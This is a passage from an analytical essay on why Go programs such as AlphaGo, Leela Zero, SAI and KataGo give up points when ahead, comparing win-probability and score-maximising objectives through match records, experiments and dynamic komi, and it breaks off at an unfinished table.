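The logistic curve shows roughly how much this objection could matter. Suppose that a program believes it leads by 10.5 points, but there is a 1 percent chance that it has misjudged a group of stones and its position is 9 points worse than it thinks. Its chance of winning is 99.8 percent if it keeps all its points and 99.4 percent if it gives up two. Giving up those points lowers its chance by 0.46 percentage points, 26 times as much as it would with no risk of misjudgment, because two points could decide the game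 if the program is wrong.

Mitsun can reasonably reply that the value network can account for many of these mistakes. It learns from the results of finished games, so if leaders sometimes misjudge a group and lose, its estimates can reflect that. But in self-play, both sides use the same network. If both misjudge a group in the same way, the mistake may go unpunished, and then the results won't show the danger. Wang and colleagues' attacking programs exploited a weakness that self-play had left in place when they captured ring-shaped groups. Spare points can protect against such a mistake if it loses fewer points than the program's lead, but a very large group is usually worth far more than that.

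Spight preferred to limit the largest possible error in an evaluation, which he found easier in points than in probabilities. He also thought that maximising territory generally maximises the chance of winning. Mitsun asked which move a program should play when these two goals favour different moves. The example of the fight shows that the goals can conflict by a lot, so Spight's rule can't hold in general, though his point about uncertain estimates doesn't depend on that rule.

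Another player, Kirby, defended AlphaGo's style, arguing that a leader should give up a few points to avoid surprises like the one in its fourth game against Lee. AlphaGo lost that game after a move that it had estimated had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. Giving up points can be sensible while the game is still contested, but Spight objected that many of the moves programs choose when ahead look silly rather than safe, especially late in the game.

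Some late moves give up points and clearly don't make the win any safer. Suppose White leads by 8.5 points, it is White's turn, and only two isolated border plays remain. One shifts the margin by 4 points in favour of whoever makes it, and the other by 2. If White takes the larger play and Black the smaller, White wins by 10.5. If White takes the smaller and Black the larger, White wins by 6.5, which is four points less. Neither order carries more risk, because the plays don't affect each other or anything else on the board.

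If White led by only half a point, taking the larger play first would win by 2.5 points and taking the smaller one first would lose by 1.5. Spight accepted that any strong program would choose the larger play this late in a game if the result depended on it, because it could read the game out to the end. The agent makes the slack choice only when its lead is large enough to win either way, as we would expect if it is indifferent to the margin.

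Later in the thread, a player called lightvector, the name under which KataGo's developer publishes its code, thought both sides were partly right. He agreed with Spight that programs were almost certainly making practical mistakes, because they sometimes gave up points without reading out the rest of the game to check that they wouldn't need them. Zen, a strong Go program, had lost games this way. It overestimated its position in one part of the board and kept giving up points elsewhere until the misjudged area decided the result.

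But lightvector also argued that slack moves lose a game only if the program has misjudged whether it needs the points, since otherwise it would have kept them. Correcting the misjudgement would prevent the loss just as well, and at the time that was a much easier way to make a program stronger. Programmers also knew from experience that maximising wins worked far better than any method of maximising expected points they had tried. They therefore had little reason to work on the endgame moves that bothered spectators.

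Slack moves can also mislead people about how well a program plays the endgame. In another thread from that year, *Zen beats pro with 2 stones handicap, another at EGC?* (2016), a player called macelee judged Zen's endgame very weak and thought it would have no chance against players of about his level without a very large lead. Someone replied that he might be seeing Zen's tendency to give up points when ahead. Distinguishing a weak endgame from this tendency would require looking at close games, where a lost point can change the winner.

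## What do game records and tests show?

AlphaGo played 13 formal games against Fan Hui, Lee Sedol and Ke Jie, and only two were decided by counting the score. These were the first game against Fan, on 5 October 2015, which AlphaGo won by 2.5 points according to the record Jasiek annotated in *AlphaGo / Fan Hui*, and the half-point win over Ke. The other 11, including all five against Lee, ended by resignation. The evidence about lost points in those games consists of people's opinions of particular moves and some of AlphaGo's own winning probabilities, which DeepMind released later.

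### The Lee Sedol match

AlphaGo's style of winning first puzzled a large audience in the second game against Lee, on 10 March 2016. Irpan (2016), who blogged during the match, reports that the commentators were puzzled by seemingly bad moves that gave up points. Move 167 looked to them like a blatant mistake that gave Lee a fighting chance. An Younggil, a professional player who analysed the match for Go Game Guru, asked whether a slack-looking move by AlphaGo "should more accurately be viewed as a declaration of victory".

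The rest of the game fits An's reading. Lee was more than ten points behind when he resigned after move 211, according to the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* (2016). Any points AlphaGo lost with move 167 did not change the result.

It is harder to say whether the move lost any points. The commentators had been unsure who was ahead, so they may also have mistaken a sound exchange for a wasted point. Hassabis said afterwards that the commentators' changes of mind had made his team less confident too, although AlphaGo's estimate of its chances kept rising in the second half of the game. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, a blog post written before the third game, points out that chess programs have found many errors in classic commentaries.

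The fifth game is better documented. Fan Hui, who contributed to AlphaGo's development after losing to it, gives AlphaGo's winning probability at several points in his commentary, *Challenge Match* (Fan, 2016). By his account, AlphaGo played White, and its estimated winning probability was 56 percent after move 26. With move 58 it made an exchange that killed a group of its own stones. Fan calls this foolish from the point of view of a human looking for the best move, but AlphaGo's winning probability barely changed. Its next move, 60, worked only because of the new situation around the dead stones, and by move 68 its estimate was above 70 percent.

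This loss of points differed from those caused by slack moves in decided games. At 56 or 70 percent, the winning probability changes sharply with the lead, so AlphaGo's estimate would have dropped if it had correctly evaluated a net loss of several points. Either AlphaGo had gained compensation elsewhere or it had misjudged the position. Hassabis called its early play in this game a "bad mistake", and Redmond thought the mistake was probably worth only about five points.

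AlphaGo's estimates also differed from commentators' assessments in the middle of the game. Fan reports that AlphaGo's estimated winning probability was 84 percent after move 90. David Ormerod of Go Game Guru thought that AlphaGo had only just drawn level by then, and the British Go Association's report has Lee slightly ahead for part of the middle game. Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016) describes commentators going back and forth about who was ahead until close to the end. AlphaGo won, but one win is weak evidence that the 84 percent estimate was accurate.

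From there AlphaGo played safely. When Lee moved to reduce its territory in the centre, AlphaGo played a solid jump at move 100 instead of defending it, which Fan took as a sign that its estimated chance of winning was very high. The estimate was 86 percent after move 106 and 92 percent at move 144. Lee resigned after move 280, about 2.5 points behind, when only half-point moves remained.

In this game, An found AlphaGo's endgame impeccable. Commentators saw AlphaGo waste points in a game it was winning by more than ten, but not in the endgame of a game it was winning by 2.5. An agent that is indifferent to the margin should behave like this, but two games judged by eye can't establish a pattern.

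In the fourth game, AlphaGo lost points because it was behind. Playing Black, it replied badly to Lee's surprising move 78 but still estimated its chance of winning at 70 percent. The estimate collapsed only at move 87, and AlphaGo then played a series of very bad moves up to move 101. The British Go Association also describes strange moves towards the end, apparently made to test Lee. These lost more points because he answered them accurately. AlphaGo resigned at move 180, once its estimate had dropped below 20 percent.

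In a losing position, a win-lose reward would encourage moves that give up points for a slim chance that the opponent makes a mistake. But Ormerod considered moves 87 to 101 typical mistakes of programs that use Monte Carlo tree search, and the game record can't show whether they were deliberate gambles or the result of a search that had gone wrong. An agent with a different reward but the same search might have played some of the same moves.

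### Narrow wins and handicaps

AlphaGo's half-point win against Ke Jie on 23 May 2017 lasted 289 moves. Hassabis's explanation of the narrow win correctly describes AlphaGo's objective, but it doesn't show that AlphaGo gave points away in this game. AlphaGo, playing White, could have led by half a point for the last hundred moves, or it could have had a ten-point lead and gradually let it shrink. Redmond's view that AlphaGo was ahead from fairly early on is consistent with both possibilities. Ke resigned the other two games, at moves 155 and 209, so they have no final margin.

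Playing again with a handicap can show how much a narrow winner had in reserve. Morandin and colleagues did this in May 2019 on a 9×9 board, with their program SAI set to maximise its winning probability like AlphaGo. Its opponent was Oh Chimin, a Korean amateur whose rating was close to a professional's. SAI won the first game by only 2.5 points. Each time SAI won, its handicap increased by two points for the next game.

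| Game | SAI's colour | Komi | Points taken from SAI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White | 7.5 | 0 | SAI wins by 2.5 |
| 2 | White | 5.5 | 2 | Oh resigns |
| 3 | White | 3.5 | 4 | Oh resigns |
| 4 | White | 1.5 | 6 | SAI resigns |
| 5 | Black | 13.5 | 6 | SAI wins by 1.5 |

SAI beat Oh when it was four points worse off, and later with six points against it. It should have lost both games if 2.5 points had been the most it could gain against Oh. Morandin and colleagues take these wins as indirect support for their analysis of the first game, in which SAI's own evaluations suggested that it started playing slack moves from move 20. The support is indirect because each handicap was tried only once or twice and Oh could have played worse in the later games.

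The fourth game was a small natural experiment because Oh repeated his moves from the third, and the two games were identical for 15 moves. SAI then chose a different move from the same board position, with komi two points less favourable to it. The change in komi had changed the result of each continuation, which led SAI to choose differently.

Handicap matches are still the usual way to compare the best programs with the best people. Lantz reports in *Go Lives* that in 2026 the Korean grandmaster Shin Jinseo started with a two-stone handicap against KataGo, lost the first game and won the next two. A result like this gives a rough idea of the gap in strength, which the margin of an even game would not if the program isn't trained to maximise its margin.

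### A blind comparison of Leela Zero and SAI

Morandin and colleagues write that AlphaGo is commonly known among Go players for suboptimal moves and small winning margins. They cite moves 210 and 214 of an AlphaGo game that professionals had analysed, and many other games in the same collection that did not end by resignation. In July 2019 they ran an experiment to quantify this.

They used Leela Zero as a stand-in for AlphaGo, again on a 9×9 board. They describe the network as recent and very strong, but identify it only by a link to a comment on the project's website. The Leela Zero project focused mainly on the 19×19 board, and volunteers supplied its small-board networks. For example, Pascutto (2018), in *Leela Zero on 9x9*, announced one that a single user had trained with 3.2 million self-play games on one graphics processor, though it may not be the network used in the experiment.

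Leela Zero played 200 games as White against W3, a fairly weak SAI network that the team still rated above strong amateurs, and won them all. SAI's strongest network, S1, had already played 200 games as White against W3, using a setting that made it play for points as well as wins, and had won 194. The team drew 20 wins at random from each set, shuffled the 40 games and removed the names.

Two strong amateurs, ranked 4 dan and 3 dan, then separately assessed all 40 games. They estimated the final score of each game, since many self-play games on this software end by resignation. They also noted whether they considered each estimate reliable and whether the winner had played any suboptimal moves. Their estimates differed by 1.5 points on average, and by 0.8 points in the 32 games where both considered their estimates reliable.

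| | Leela Zero | SAI, seeking points |
|---|---|---|
| Wins in 200 games | 200 | 194 |
| Mean margin in 20 sampled wins | 6.3 | 16.0 |
| Mean margin, reliable estimates only | 6.0 | 15.0 |
| Sampled wins without a suboptimal move | 11 | 18 |

The difference in margin is far larger than the assessors' disagreements, and the team calculated a probability below 0.001 of seeing it by chance. The evidence for the difference in suboptimal moves is weaker. The team's test gives a probability of 0.013, but it uses an approximation that is rough for such small numbers. Fisher's exact test on the same counts gives 0.03.

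The count of suboptimal moves also depends on what the assessors, two good amateurs, could notice. If the team was right that W3 played better than a strong amateur, both programs were well above the assessors' level, and the assessors could have missed a subtle loss of a point. They found no suboptimal moves in 11 of Leela Zero's games and 18 of SAI's, but the true numbers of games without any may be lower.

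Several things besides the objective could explain why one program won by more than the other in this experiment. The two programs had different networks, trained on different games. SAI's network received extra information about the board, such as which groups were down to their last empty neighbouring point, and it was trained on games with many different komi values. W3 also came from SAI's training, so S1 may have been better prepared for W3's style of play.

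The team also compared two objectives using the same networks. Three strong SAI networks, including S1, played W3 with the ordinary objective, the probability of winning, and with the blind-test setting, which averages that probability over a range of komi values. As White, they won 97.2 percent of games with the ordinary objective, by an average of 7.5 points, and 96.5 percent with the blind-test setting, by an average of 16.6 points.

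This is better evidence that the objective matters, because the margin rose by about nine points with the same networks and the same opponent. That is nearly as much as the difference between Leela Zero and SAI in the blind test. Most of SAI's six losses probably came from its being weaker than Leela Zero rather than from seeking points, since the networks lost 2.8 percent of their games, or between five and six in 200, even when they were not seeking points.

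SAI, rather than a human, estimated the margins in this second experiment. To score a resigned game, the program searched the final position and took the median of the scores its network predicted there. The team checked the method on 20 games with an expert.

Even this comparison changes only what the search maximises when it chooses a move. All the networks had learned from wins and losses alone, so the comparison doesn't show what they would have learned from a reward based on points. It does show that a network trained on wins and losses can hold enough information about the score to win by nine points more when the search favours a larger margin.

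### KataGo against perfect play

Unlike these tests, *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) could compare a program's move with the best possible one, because it used endgames simple enough for a computer to solve exactly. Its solver handles positions in which safe stones divide the unfinished parts of the board into separate areas. It works out the value of each area and combines the results, which lets it solve endgames of more than 60 moves.

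The first test set was 22 problems from *Mathematical Go*, a book by Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. In every problem White moves first and wins by half a point if both sides play perfectly, so White loses the game if it gives up a single point. The second set contained modified versions of the same problems, with the areas more clearly separated. The third came from letting the solver play out nine of the modified problems and keeping the position after each move, with komi adjusted for captures. The fourth consisted of simplified versions of one large problem, called C.11.

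The table gives the share of positions in which KataGo, with a strong network, chose an optimal move. Each figure averages five runs.

| Positions | Number | Network alone | With 100 search passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 22 | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Modified problems | 22 | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Positions from perfect games | 126 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Simplified versions of C.11 | 371 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

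KataGo chose wrongly in about a quarter of the original problems, even with some search. The later positions were much easier, partly because less of the board was open and many of them had four to ten winning moves instead of one or two. A small, weak network did far worse on the original problems, where it scored 43.6 percent after the same amount of search.

More search didn't reliably fix the errors. Husna and Müller doubled the amount of search ten times, up to 102,400 passes, and the strong network's success rate first rose and then fell. In one problem KataGo never chose the only winning move, and it rated every move's chance of winning below 40 percent. In the modified version of C.11 it found a winning move after 1,600 passes, then switched to a losing one when it searched further. It rated the losing moves in that problem as highly as the winning ones.

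Husna and Müller also had KataGo play the positions out against the solver, using the strong network and 500 passes per move. KataGo kept the win in 90.8 percent of games that started from the perfect-game positions. A program that picks the right move 98 times in 100 can still lose about one game in eleven, because a game requires many correct moves in a row and one mistake is enough to lose a half-point lead. KataGo won every game from the simplified C.11 positions. It had failed to solve one of these at any search depth, but the side to move there was already losing, so the error couldn't change the winner.

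Another result bears more directly on the question of indifference. In many of the positions, one move was the most valuable under combinatorial game theory, the mathematics of games that split into independent parts, but other moves could also be optimal for the board as a whole. With 100 passes on the simplified C.11 positions, the strong network always found an optimal move, but it found the most valuable one only 73.8 percent of the time. On the perfect-game positions, it found an optimal move 97.6 percent of the time and the most valuable one 85 percent of the time.

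Husna and Müller suggest that KataGo concentrates on finding any win and doesn't learn small differences in the strength of moves, as saturation would lead us to expect. But a move that is optimal overall loses no points against perfect play, so choosing it over the locally most valuable move isn't necessarily a sign that KataGo is neglecting the margin. KataGo also gives some weight to the score, which makes it a poor proxy for a program with a pure win-lose reward. Husna and Müller say that they didn't run detailed enough experiments to explain the failures. They noticed that KataGo had trouble with long corridors of similar value, where it often preferred a simple capture worth slightly less. It seems more likely that KataGo misjudged the values than that it judged them correctly and disregarded the difference.

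### Have lost points cost games?

AlphaGo lost only one of its 13 formal games, the fourth against Lee. The trouble began with a misreading at move 79, and AlphaGo's later moves may have made things worse. Ormerod and An thought Lee was ahead by move 92, but An named AlphaGo's move 105 as the final losing move. If he was right, AlphaGo could still have saved the game while it was playing the bad moves from 87 to 101, so the points it lost in those moves may have mattered. However, it lost them while trying to recover, not through carelessness with a lead.

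Leela Zero's games against W3 allow a rough estimate of how often slack moves made while ahead lose the game. The assessors noticed suboptimal moves in nine of its 20 sampled wins. If that proportion holds for all 200 games, about 90 contained such a move, and Leela Zero won every one of them. Zero losses in 90 games is compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 3 percent. The estimate applies only to a small board and an opponent much weaker than the program. A stronger opponent would give the program fewer large leads in which to play slack moves, but would also be more likely to take advantage if the program misjudged a lead.

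The clearest reports of losses caused by slack play are lightvector's recollections of Zen, but he gave no game counts or records to show how often this happened.

KataGo's failure on C.11 shows how the same thing could happen to a much stronger program. It gave losing moves a high chance of winning in a position where White had half a point to spare, so its estimates gave no sign that the next point would decide the game. A preference for larger margins would have helped only if KataGo could identify the moves worth more points, and in these endgames it often couldn't. Berlekamp and Wolfe composed their problems to be difficult, so an error rate on them is weak evidence about ordinary games.

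More direct evidence would be a game in which a program gave up two points while its estimated chance of winning was close to 100 percent, then lost by half a point when the score was counted. AlphaGo's formal games include no such case, because its only loss ended in resignation.

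## What happens when the agent is rewarded for points instead?

Go programmers tried maximising points before they tried maximising wins. In 1993 Bernd Brügmann wrote the first Go program that chose its moves by rollouts. As *Monte-Carlo Go Developments* explains, it rated each move by the average score of the rollouts that included it. Coulom's program Crazy Stone, one of the first to combine rollouts with a search tree, also began by using the score of each simulated game as its value, as *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2006) describes.

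That version of Crazy Stone won a six-round online tournament for 9×9 programs, although Coulom thought luck had a lot to do with it. In 100-game matches, it won 61 percent against Indigo, another Monte Carlo program. Against GNU Go, a conventional program, it won 25 percent with four minutes per game and 36 percent with sixteen. Coulom blamed most of the losses against GNU Go on tactics too deep for the search and didn't mention overreaching for points.

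### The switch to counting wins

By November 2007, Crazy Stone picked the move with the best winning rate. Coulom's (2007) lecture slides, *Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Crazy Stone*, describe its playing style under headings such as "Win by 0.5, Lose by a lot". Other slides show speculative attacks meant to provoke a blunder. Nine years later, AlphaGo's audience found the same narrow wins and reckless moves in lost positions odd. The slides give a programmer's impressions of individual games, though, and no average margins.

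Crazy Stone had become much stronger by then, and it beat the program KCC Igo by 15 games to 4 on the full board. But Coulom had also added move patterns learned from human games and a method for narrowing the search, and he gives no separate figure for the effect of counting wins.

Brian Sheppard, who had written his own Go program, also gives no figure, but he explains why counting wins worked better. In a 2019 mailing-list discussion of *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, he pointed out that rollouts are random, so every position offers chances to win or lose by a lot. An occasional big win can raise a move's average score even if most of its rollouts end in small losses. For example, if nine rollouts after a move lose by 2.5 points and the tenth wins by 40.5, the average is +1.8. A program that averages scores would prefer this move to one that wins every rollout by half a point.

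Some programmers tried to correct for this without giving up scores. The original version of MonteGNU, a Monte Carlo program discussed on GNU Go's mailing list, divided each move's average score by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. Farnebäck (2006), in *MonteGNU. Stat questions*, explained that ranking moves by this ratio is equivalent to ranking them by winning probability if the scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. In that case

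p = Φ(μ/σ)

where μ is the average score, σ is the standard deviation and Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A move with an average of 3 points and a standard deviation of 5 has a ratio of 0.6 and wins 73 percent of the time. A move with an average of 8 and a standard deviation of 20 has a ratio of 0.4 and wins 66 percent. The plain average favours the second move and the ratio favours the first.

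Farnebäck knew the assumption was wrong but expected the ratio to be meaningful anyway. It can fail badly when a large group of stones lives in some rollouts and dies in others, because the scores then form two separate clusters.

The formula also suggests that counting wins helped for some reason other than reducing random error. If scores follow a bell curve and the game is even, detecting a small change in the lead takes about 57 percent more rollouts with wins than with scores, because a win by 0.5 counts the same as a win by 40.5. Rare, extreme scores could reverse that comparison. But the main weakness of averaging scores is that it ignores the risk of each move.

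### Chen's test with a conventional program

The case for maximising wins predates Crazy Stone. Chen (2004) argued in *Maximizing the chance of winning in searching Go game trees* that playing for the highest expected territory would make sense if the players were betting a dollar a point, but not in a tournament. In a tournament game he gave as an example, his own program, Go Intellect, was about 20 points ahead and could have made the win nearly certain by protecting a group of stones. Instead it played a move that seemed to gain more territory, and it later lost the group and the game.

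Chen then built an experimental version that maximised its estimated chance of winning. It did well in positions without unsettled fights but slightly worse than the ordinary version in positions with them. He blamed the program's poor estimates of how likely each outcome of a fight was.

In quiet positions, the two versions had less to disagree about. After move 100, Chen estimated the chance of winning as

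p = ½(1 + S/F)

where S is the lead in points and F is the number of empty points along unfinished borders. (If S is larger than F, p is 1, and if S is below −F, p is 0.) A lead of 20 with 40 such points gives a 75 percent chance. For a given F, more points mean a higher chance of winning, so the two objectives mostly favour the same moves. They conflict more often when a fight is unsettled, and those were the positions in which the experimental version did worse.

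Chen's result shows that a better objective can produce a weaker player if the program can't estimate it well. In the tournament game, estimating the chance of winning would have helped only if Go Intellect had detected that its group was in danger. Rollouts made this much easier, because they play fights out and show directly how often each side wins. Go Intellect improved when it kept its territory-based search and used the estimated chance of winning to adjust it, for example by attacking less when ahead.

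### Was the lesson overstated?

According to Sheppard, many people concluded from the success of counting wins that Go programs should never use the score, a view he wrote had "long been known to be overstated". A program that counts only wins readily gives up points when it is ahead, which sometimes makes it lose games unnecessarily. A larger lead should make winning easier, and it also makes it easier to distinguish winning positions from losing ones using rollouts.

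If rollout scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points, a player who leads by 10 points wins 75 percent of rollouts and a player who leads by one point wins 53 percent. Coulom estimated that measuring a winning rate to within one percentage point takes about 10,000 rollouts. A program that lets a ten-point lead shrink to one would therefore need far more rollouts to detect that it is still ahead.

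Sheppard was writing from memory and gave no game counts, but his account agrees with lightvector's recollection that Zen lost games by giving up points. Both describe programs that used rollouts. AlphaGo Zero's value network doesn't use random rollouts, so their noise can't obscure a narrow lead, although the network can misjudge one for other reasons. Sheppard agreed that maximising the average score had made programs weaker. He also mentioned methods that kept winning as the main goal but gave the score some influence, so his objection was to ignoring the score completely.

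### Perfect play and averages

With perfect play, a player who maximises the margin also wins every winnable game. Let m be the largest margin the player can guarantee from a position. If the player can force a win, m is at least 0.5 points, the smallest possible winning margin, so securing m wins the game.

A move that guarantees a win doesn't necessarily maximise the margin. Suppose three moves guarantee margins of +20.5, +0.5 and −1.5. A player who maximises the guaranteed margin must choose the first, while a player who only wants to win can choose either of the first two. If every move loses, the player who only wants to win has no preference, but the one who maximises margin still tries to lose by as little as possible.

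The argument depends on the agent maximising its guaranteed margin rather than its average margin. Even a player who understood Go perfectly might give up a guaranteed half-point win for a larger average margin if the opponent often made mistakes, as in the earlier choice between moves A and B.

Chen believed that Go4++, a conventional program written by Michael Reiss, maximised a pessimistic score, which assumes that all of its own unsafe groups die and all of the opponent's survive. If that score is positive and the program has judged correctly which groups are safe, it should win. This objective uses only points, but it discourages the kind of gamble that maximising the average score encourages.

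A tree search gets closer to the guaranteed margin as it explores more, but can take a long time to do so. Coulom tested several ways of combining the scores in Crazy Stone's tree by comparing each estimate with the result of a search twice as long. After 512 simulated games, the plain average of the scores was too low by a mean of 5.8 points, because it included poor moves that the search had tried. The score of the best-looking move was too high by a mean of 12.7 points, because that move often looked best only through luck in the simulations. After 262,144 games, both errors were below 0.6 points. Some of the error would cancel when the program compared two moves, but in a short search the rest could easily hide a difference of a few points between them.

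A toy game published by the mathematics magazine Chalkdust shows that a strategy can maximise expected score and still always lose. A player has ten turns and can toss up to ten coins on each, gaining a point for every head and losing one for every tail. The opponent finishes with 5 points. The coins are fair, so the player's expected score is 0 with any strategy. Tossing no coins at all therefore does as well as any other strategy on expected score, but it always leaves the player 5 points behind.

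Tossing all 100 coins wins 31 percent of the time. The best strategy wins 51 percent by stopping once the score reaches 6 and taking large gambles when behind. Its final scores are always even, so every win has a score of at least 6. Since the average score is 0, the losing scores must average about −6 or less, which is at least 11 points behind the opponent. This is the pattern of narrow wins and heavy losses in Coulom's heading. In Go, good moves usually raise both the expected margin and the chance of winning, so the conflict between the two goals is much less extreme.

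### The Leela Zero Score experiment

None of this shows what happens when a program like AlphaGo Zero learns from points throughout its training. Pasqualini and colleagues found no evidence in the literature for the common claim that this didn't work. To test the claim, they adapted Leela Zero to predict and maximise the final score, and called the result Leela Zero Score.

The researchers used a 9×9 board to save computing time. Based on how computation grows with board size, they estimated that this made self-play roughly 800 times faster. The training target for each position was the final score, a whole number from −81 to 81, which they divided by 81 to fit the range −1 to 1. The search then averaged predicted scores instead of winning probabilities. They also turned off resignation so that every game produced a score.

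In each training cycle, the current best network played 2,000 games against itself, and a new network trained on games from recent cycles. As in AlphaGo Zero's training, the new network had to win 55 percent of 400 games against the best one to replace it. During training, the team enlarged the network four times and raised the search from 100 to 400 passes per move. They had decided in advance to stop after 40 cycles without a replacement, which happened after about 1.4 million self-play games.

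The best network clearly learned to play Go. The team tested it against four SAI networks, which played to maximise their winning probability. Its results appear below beside those predicted by the Elo rating formula, in which a 400-point advantage means odds of ten to one. The predictions assume that Leela Zero Score has the rating implied by its 48 percent result.

| Opponent's approximate rating | Games won by Leela Zero Score | Prediction from the Elo formula |
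|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 98.5% | 99.7% |
| 2500 | 92.5% | 94% |
| 3000 | 48% | 48% |
| 3500 | 15.5% | 5% |

Pasqualini and colleagues then compared 14 networks from different stages of the run with 32 SAI networks, in 207 matches of 20 games. Leela Zero Score was consistently weaker than SAI had been after the same number of self-play games. The difference was about 1,500 rating points at 200,000 games and stayed roughly constant after that. They calculated that the final Leela Zero Score would beat the final SAI only once in 5,623 games.

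That last figure is too precise. Leela Zero Score won three times as often as the formula predicted against the network rated 3500, but in an earlier test it had lost every game to another network with the same rating. Extrapolating the formula to a gap of 1,500 points is even riskier. But SAI's advantage is so large that it was probably the stronger program despite any error in the estimate.

Leela Zero Score fell behind SAI early, while it was still learning the basics, and then improved at about the same rate. Scores vary wildly in games between beginners, so the score may have been a poor guide to good moves at that stage. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

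### Overreaching against a human

Leela Zero Score also played 15 games against Carlo Metta, a strong amateur and one of the paper's authors, and lost 14. It used 400 search passes per move in ten games and 20,000 in the other five, which included its only win. It had a clear advantage several times but still lost.

In balanced positions, the program trained on points repeatedly tried to increase the score difference when it could have settled for a narrow win, and its attacks failed so badly that it lost. Pasqualini and colleagues suggest that training on points directly caused this. An agent that maximises its expected margin would take such risks if the possible gain were large enough. But they also describe the attacks as self-delusional. If an attack was bound to fail, it lowered the expected margin as well as the chance of winning, so the program must have misjudged the position.

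Another weakness is harder to explain by the training goal. The program seemed unable to sacrifice a few stones for a better final result, and it didn't foresee such sacrifices by its opponent. An agent trained on points should make sacrifices that improve its score, so missing them suggests weak reading or poor value estimates. Metta's games therefore don't show how much of the overreaching came from the objective and how much from the program's weak play.

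### Other possible causes of the weak result

Pasqualini and colleagues conclude that the experiment demonstrates the limits of training directly on the score difference. Changing the target in an otherwise familiar method did produce a much weaker player, but they ran the training only once, and several of their choices could have made the result worse.

The most serious concern is the scale of the scores. Dividing by 81 turns a two-point difference into 0.025, even when those two points decide the game. With win-lose values, the difference could be close to 2. Suppose two moves have equal priors, one is two points worse, and the search makes 400 passes with an exploration constant of 1. By the earlier formula for visit shares, the worse move gets about 38 percent of the visits when the search compares scaled scores. If the search instead compared winning probabilities, and these were 62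 percent for the better move and 18 percent for the worse one, the worse move would get about 3 percent.

The program would still choose the better move in a match if its estimates were accurate. But the policy network learns from the visit counts, so its preference for that move would be much weaker. An exploration constant suited to win-lose values may be far too large for scaled scores, and the team's list of changes doesn't include a new constant.

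Dividing the score by 81 could also have weakened the training of the value estimates. With a squared error, a prediction that misses the score by ten points adds only (10/81)² ≈ 0.015 to the total error, while a win-lose network that outputs 0 in an even game adds 1. If the weight of the policy error stayed the same, errors in the predicted score had much less influence on training. Both problems would be worse if the same method were used on a 19×19 board, because dividing by 361 would make two points count for less than 0.006.

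The choice of opponent also complicates the comparison, because SAI's winning-probability curve means it differs from Leela Zero Score in more than its training target. A cleaner comparison would have trained ordinary Leela Zero and Leela Zero Score on the same board with the same schedule, changing only the target, and repeated both runs several times.

The small board makes the result hard to apply to ordinary Go. On a 9×9 board, a single captured group can fill much of the space, so one fight can swing the score from a large win to a large loss. A 19×19 game usually has more separate areas, and gains in one can offset losses in another. That might make the average score a better guide to who will win, but larger fights would also let the agent gamble more points at once.

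The promotion rule could have affected the result in either direction. Pasqualini and colleagues chose it because they wanted a network that won by maximising its score. It favoured networks that were good at winning, which should have helped in the matches against SAI. But a new network that scored many more points without winning 55 percent of its games could not replace the old one, so its improvements never reached the self-play data. The stopping rule also counted such cycles as failures, so it may have ended the run while the program was still getting better at maximising its score.

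All the tests also measured the program by how often it won. Pasqualini and colleagues don't report its average margin, or whether it beat weak opponents by more points than SAI did.

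## How have Go programs been made to value points without losing strength?

Leela Zero Score replaced winning with points as its goal and became a much weaker player. Other programmers kept winning as the main goal and gave points a smaller influence. Much of this work began with handicap games, where a program that maximises only its chance of winning has trouble from the first move.

### Why handicap games are hard

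In a handicap game, Black usually places between two and nine stones before White's first move, and komi drops to 0.5. According to Baudiš (2011), in *MCTS with Information Sharing*, each extra stone is worth about 14 points, so White starts a six-stone game more than 70 points behind. Baudiš developed Pachi, an open-source program that evaluated positions by rollouts. Programs of that time needed a handicap to have a chance against professionals. In 2011 Pachi received a seven-stone handicap and beat Zhou Junxun, one of the top professionals.

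A program that takes six handicap stones starts with a winning probability near 1, and a program that gives them starts near 0. Saturation normally sets in late in a one-sided game, but here it is present from the first move. Suppose that rollout scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points and that the program leads by 30. It wins 97.7 percent of its rollouts, or 96.9 percent after a move that gives up two points. In an even game, the same loss would lower its win rate from 50 to 44.7 percent. Rollout results vary less when nearly all of them are wins, but the program still needs more than four times as many rollouts to detect the two-point loss as it would in an even game.

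At the end of a game, those two points may never matter. But in a handicap game the opponent is stronger and has the whole game to catch up, so every slack move uses up part of the advantage. The rollouts don't reflect this danger because they choose moves for both sides in the same way.

Giving a handicap causes a different problem. Baudiš observes that a strong human giving a handicap plays patiently and waits for mistakes. A program picks the move that wins the most rollouts. When it is losing almost every rollout, this tends to be the move that the rollouts misjudge most, often a trick that the opponent can easily refute.

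### Dynamic komi

Dynamic komi changes the komi only inside the search, to make the game look closer than it is. A program that is far ahead adds imaginary points to its opponent's score in each rollout before recording who won, and one that is far behind adds them to its own. The program still counts only wins and losses, but it decides them by the adjusted score.

Go players had long suggested dynamic komi to programmers, who were sceptical because it deliberately puts inaccurate results into the search tree. Althöfer (2012) discusses a manual version. Two programs, Many Faces of Go and Aya, were already using automatic versions when Baudiš did his research.

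His simplest version depends only on the handicap and the move number:

extra komi = 7 × (number of handicap stones) × (1 − move number/200)

With six stones, Black charges itself 42 points at the start, 21 points at move 100 and nothing from move 200 onwards.

Pachi uses a more flexible version that adjusts the imaginary komi in response to its rollouts. It divides each search into short slices and checks after each one how often it has been winning under the current komi. If the rate is above 50 percent, it raises the komi against itself by one point. If the rate is below 45 percent, it lowers the komi by a point, and it can keep lowering it until the komi is in its own favour. When Pachi leads by 30 points, the komi rises until Pachi wins only about half of its rollouts. A move that gives up two points then lowers its win rate by about 5 percentage points, instead of 0.8 without the imaginary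 komi.

Near the end of a game, one point of komi can change the result of most rollouts, so the extra komi Pachi sets against itself could jump back and forth. Pachi therefore never reuses an amount that has pushed its winning rate below 45 percent. It limits komi in its own favour to 30 points and removes it once the game is 95 percent over, so that it can still detect a lost game and resign. It uses the simple formula for the first 20 moves because the adjustments were unstable in the opening.

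Baudiš tested this version in even games against Pachi without dynamic komi.

| Thinking time per game | Games won with dynamic komi |
|---|---|
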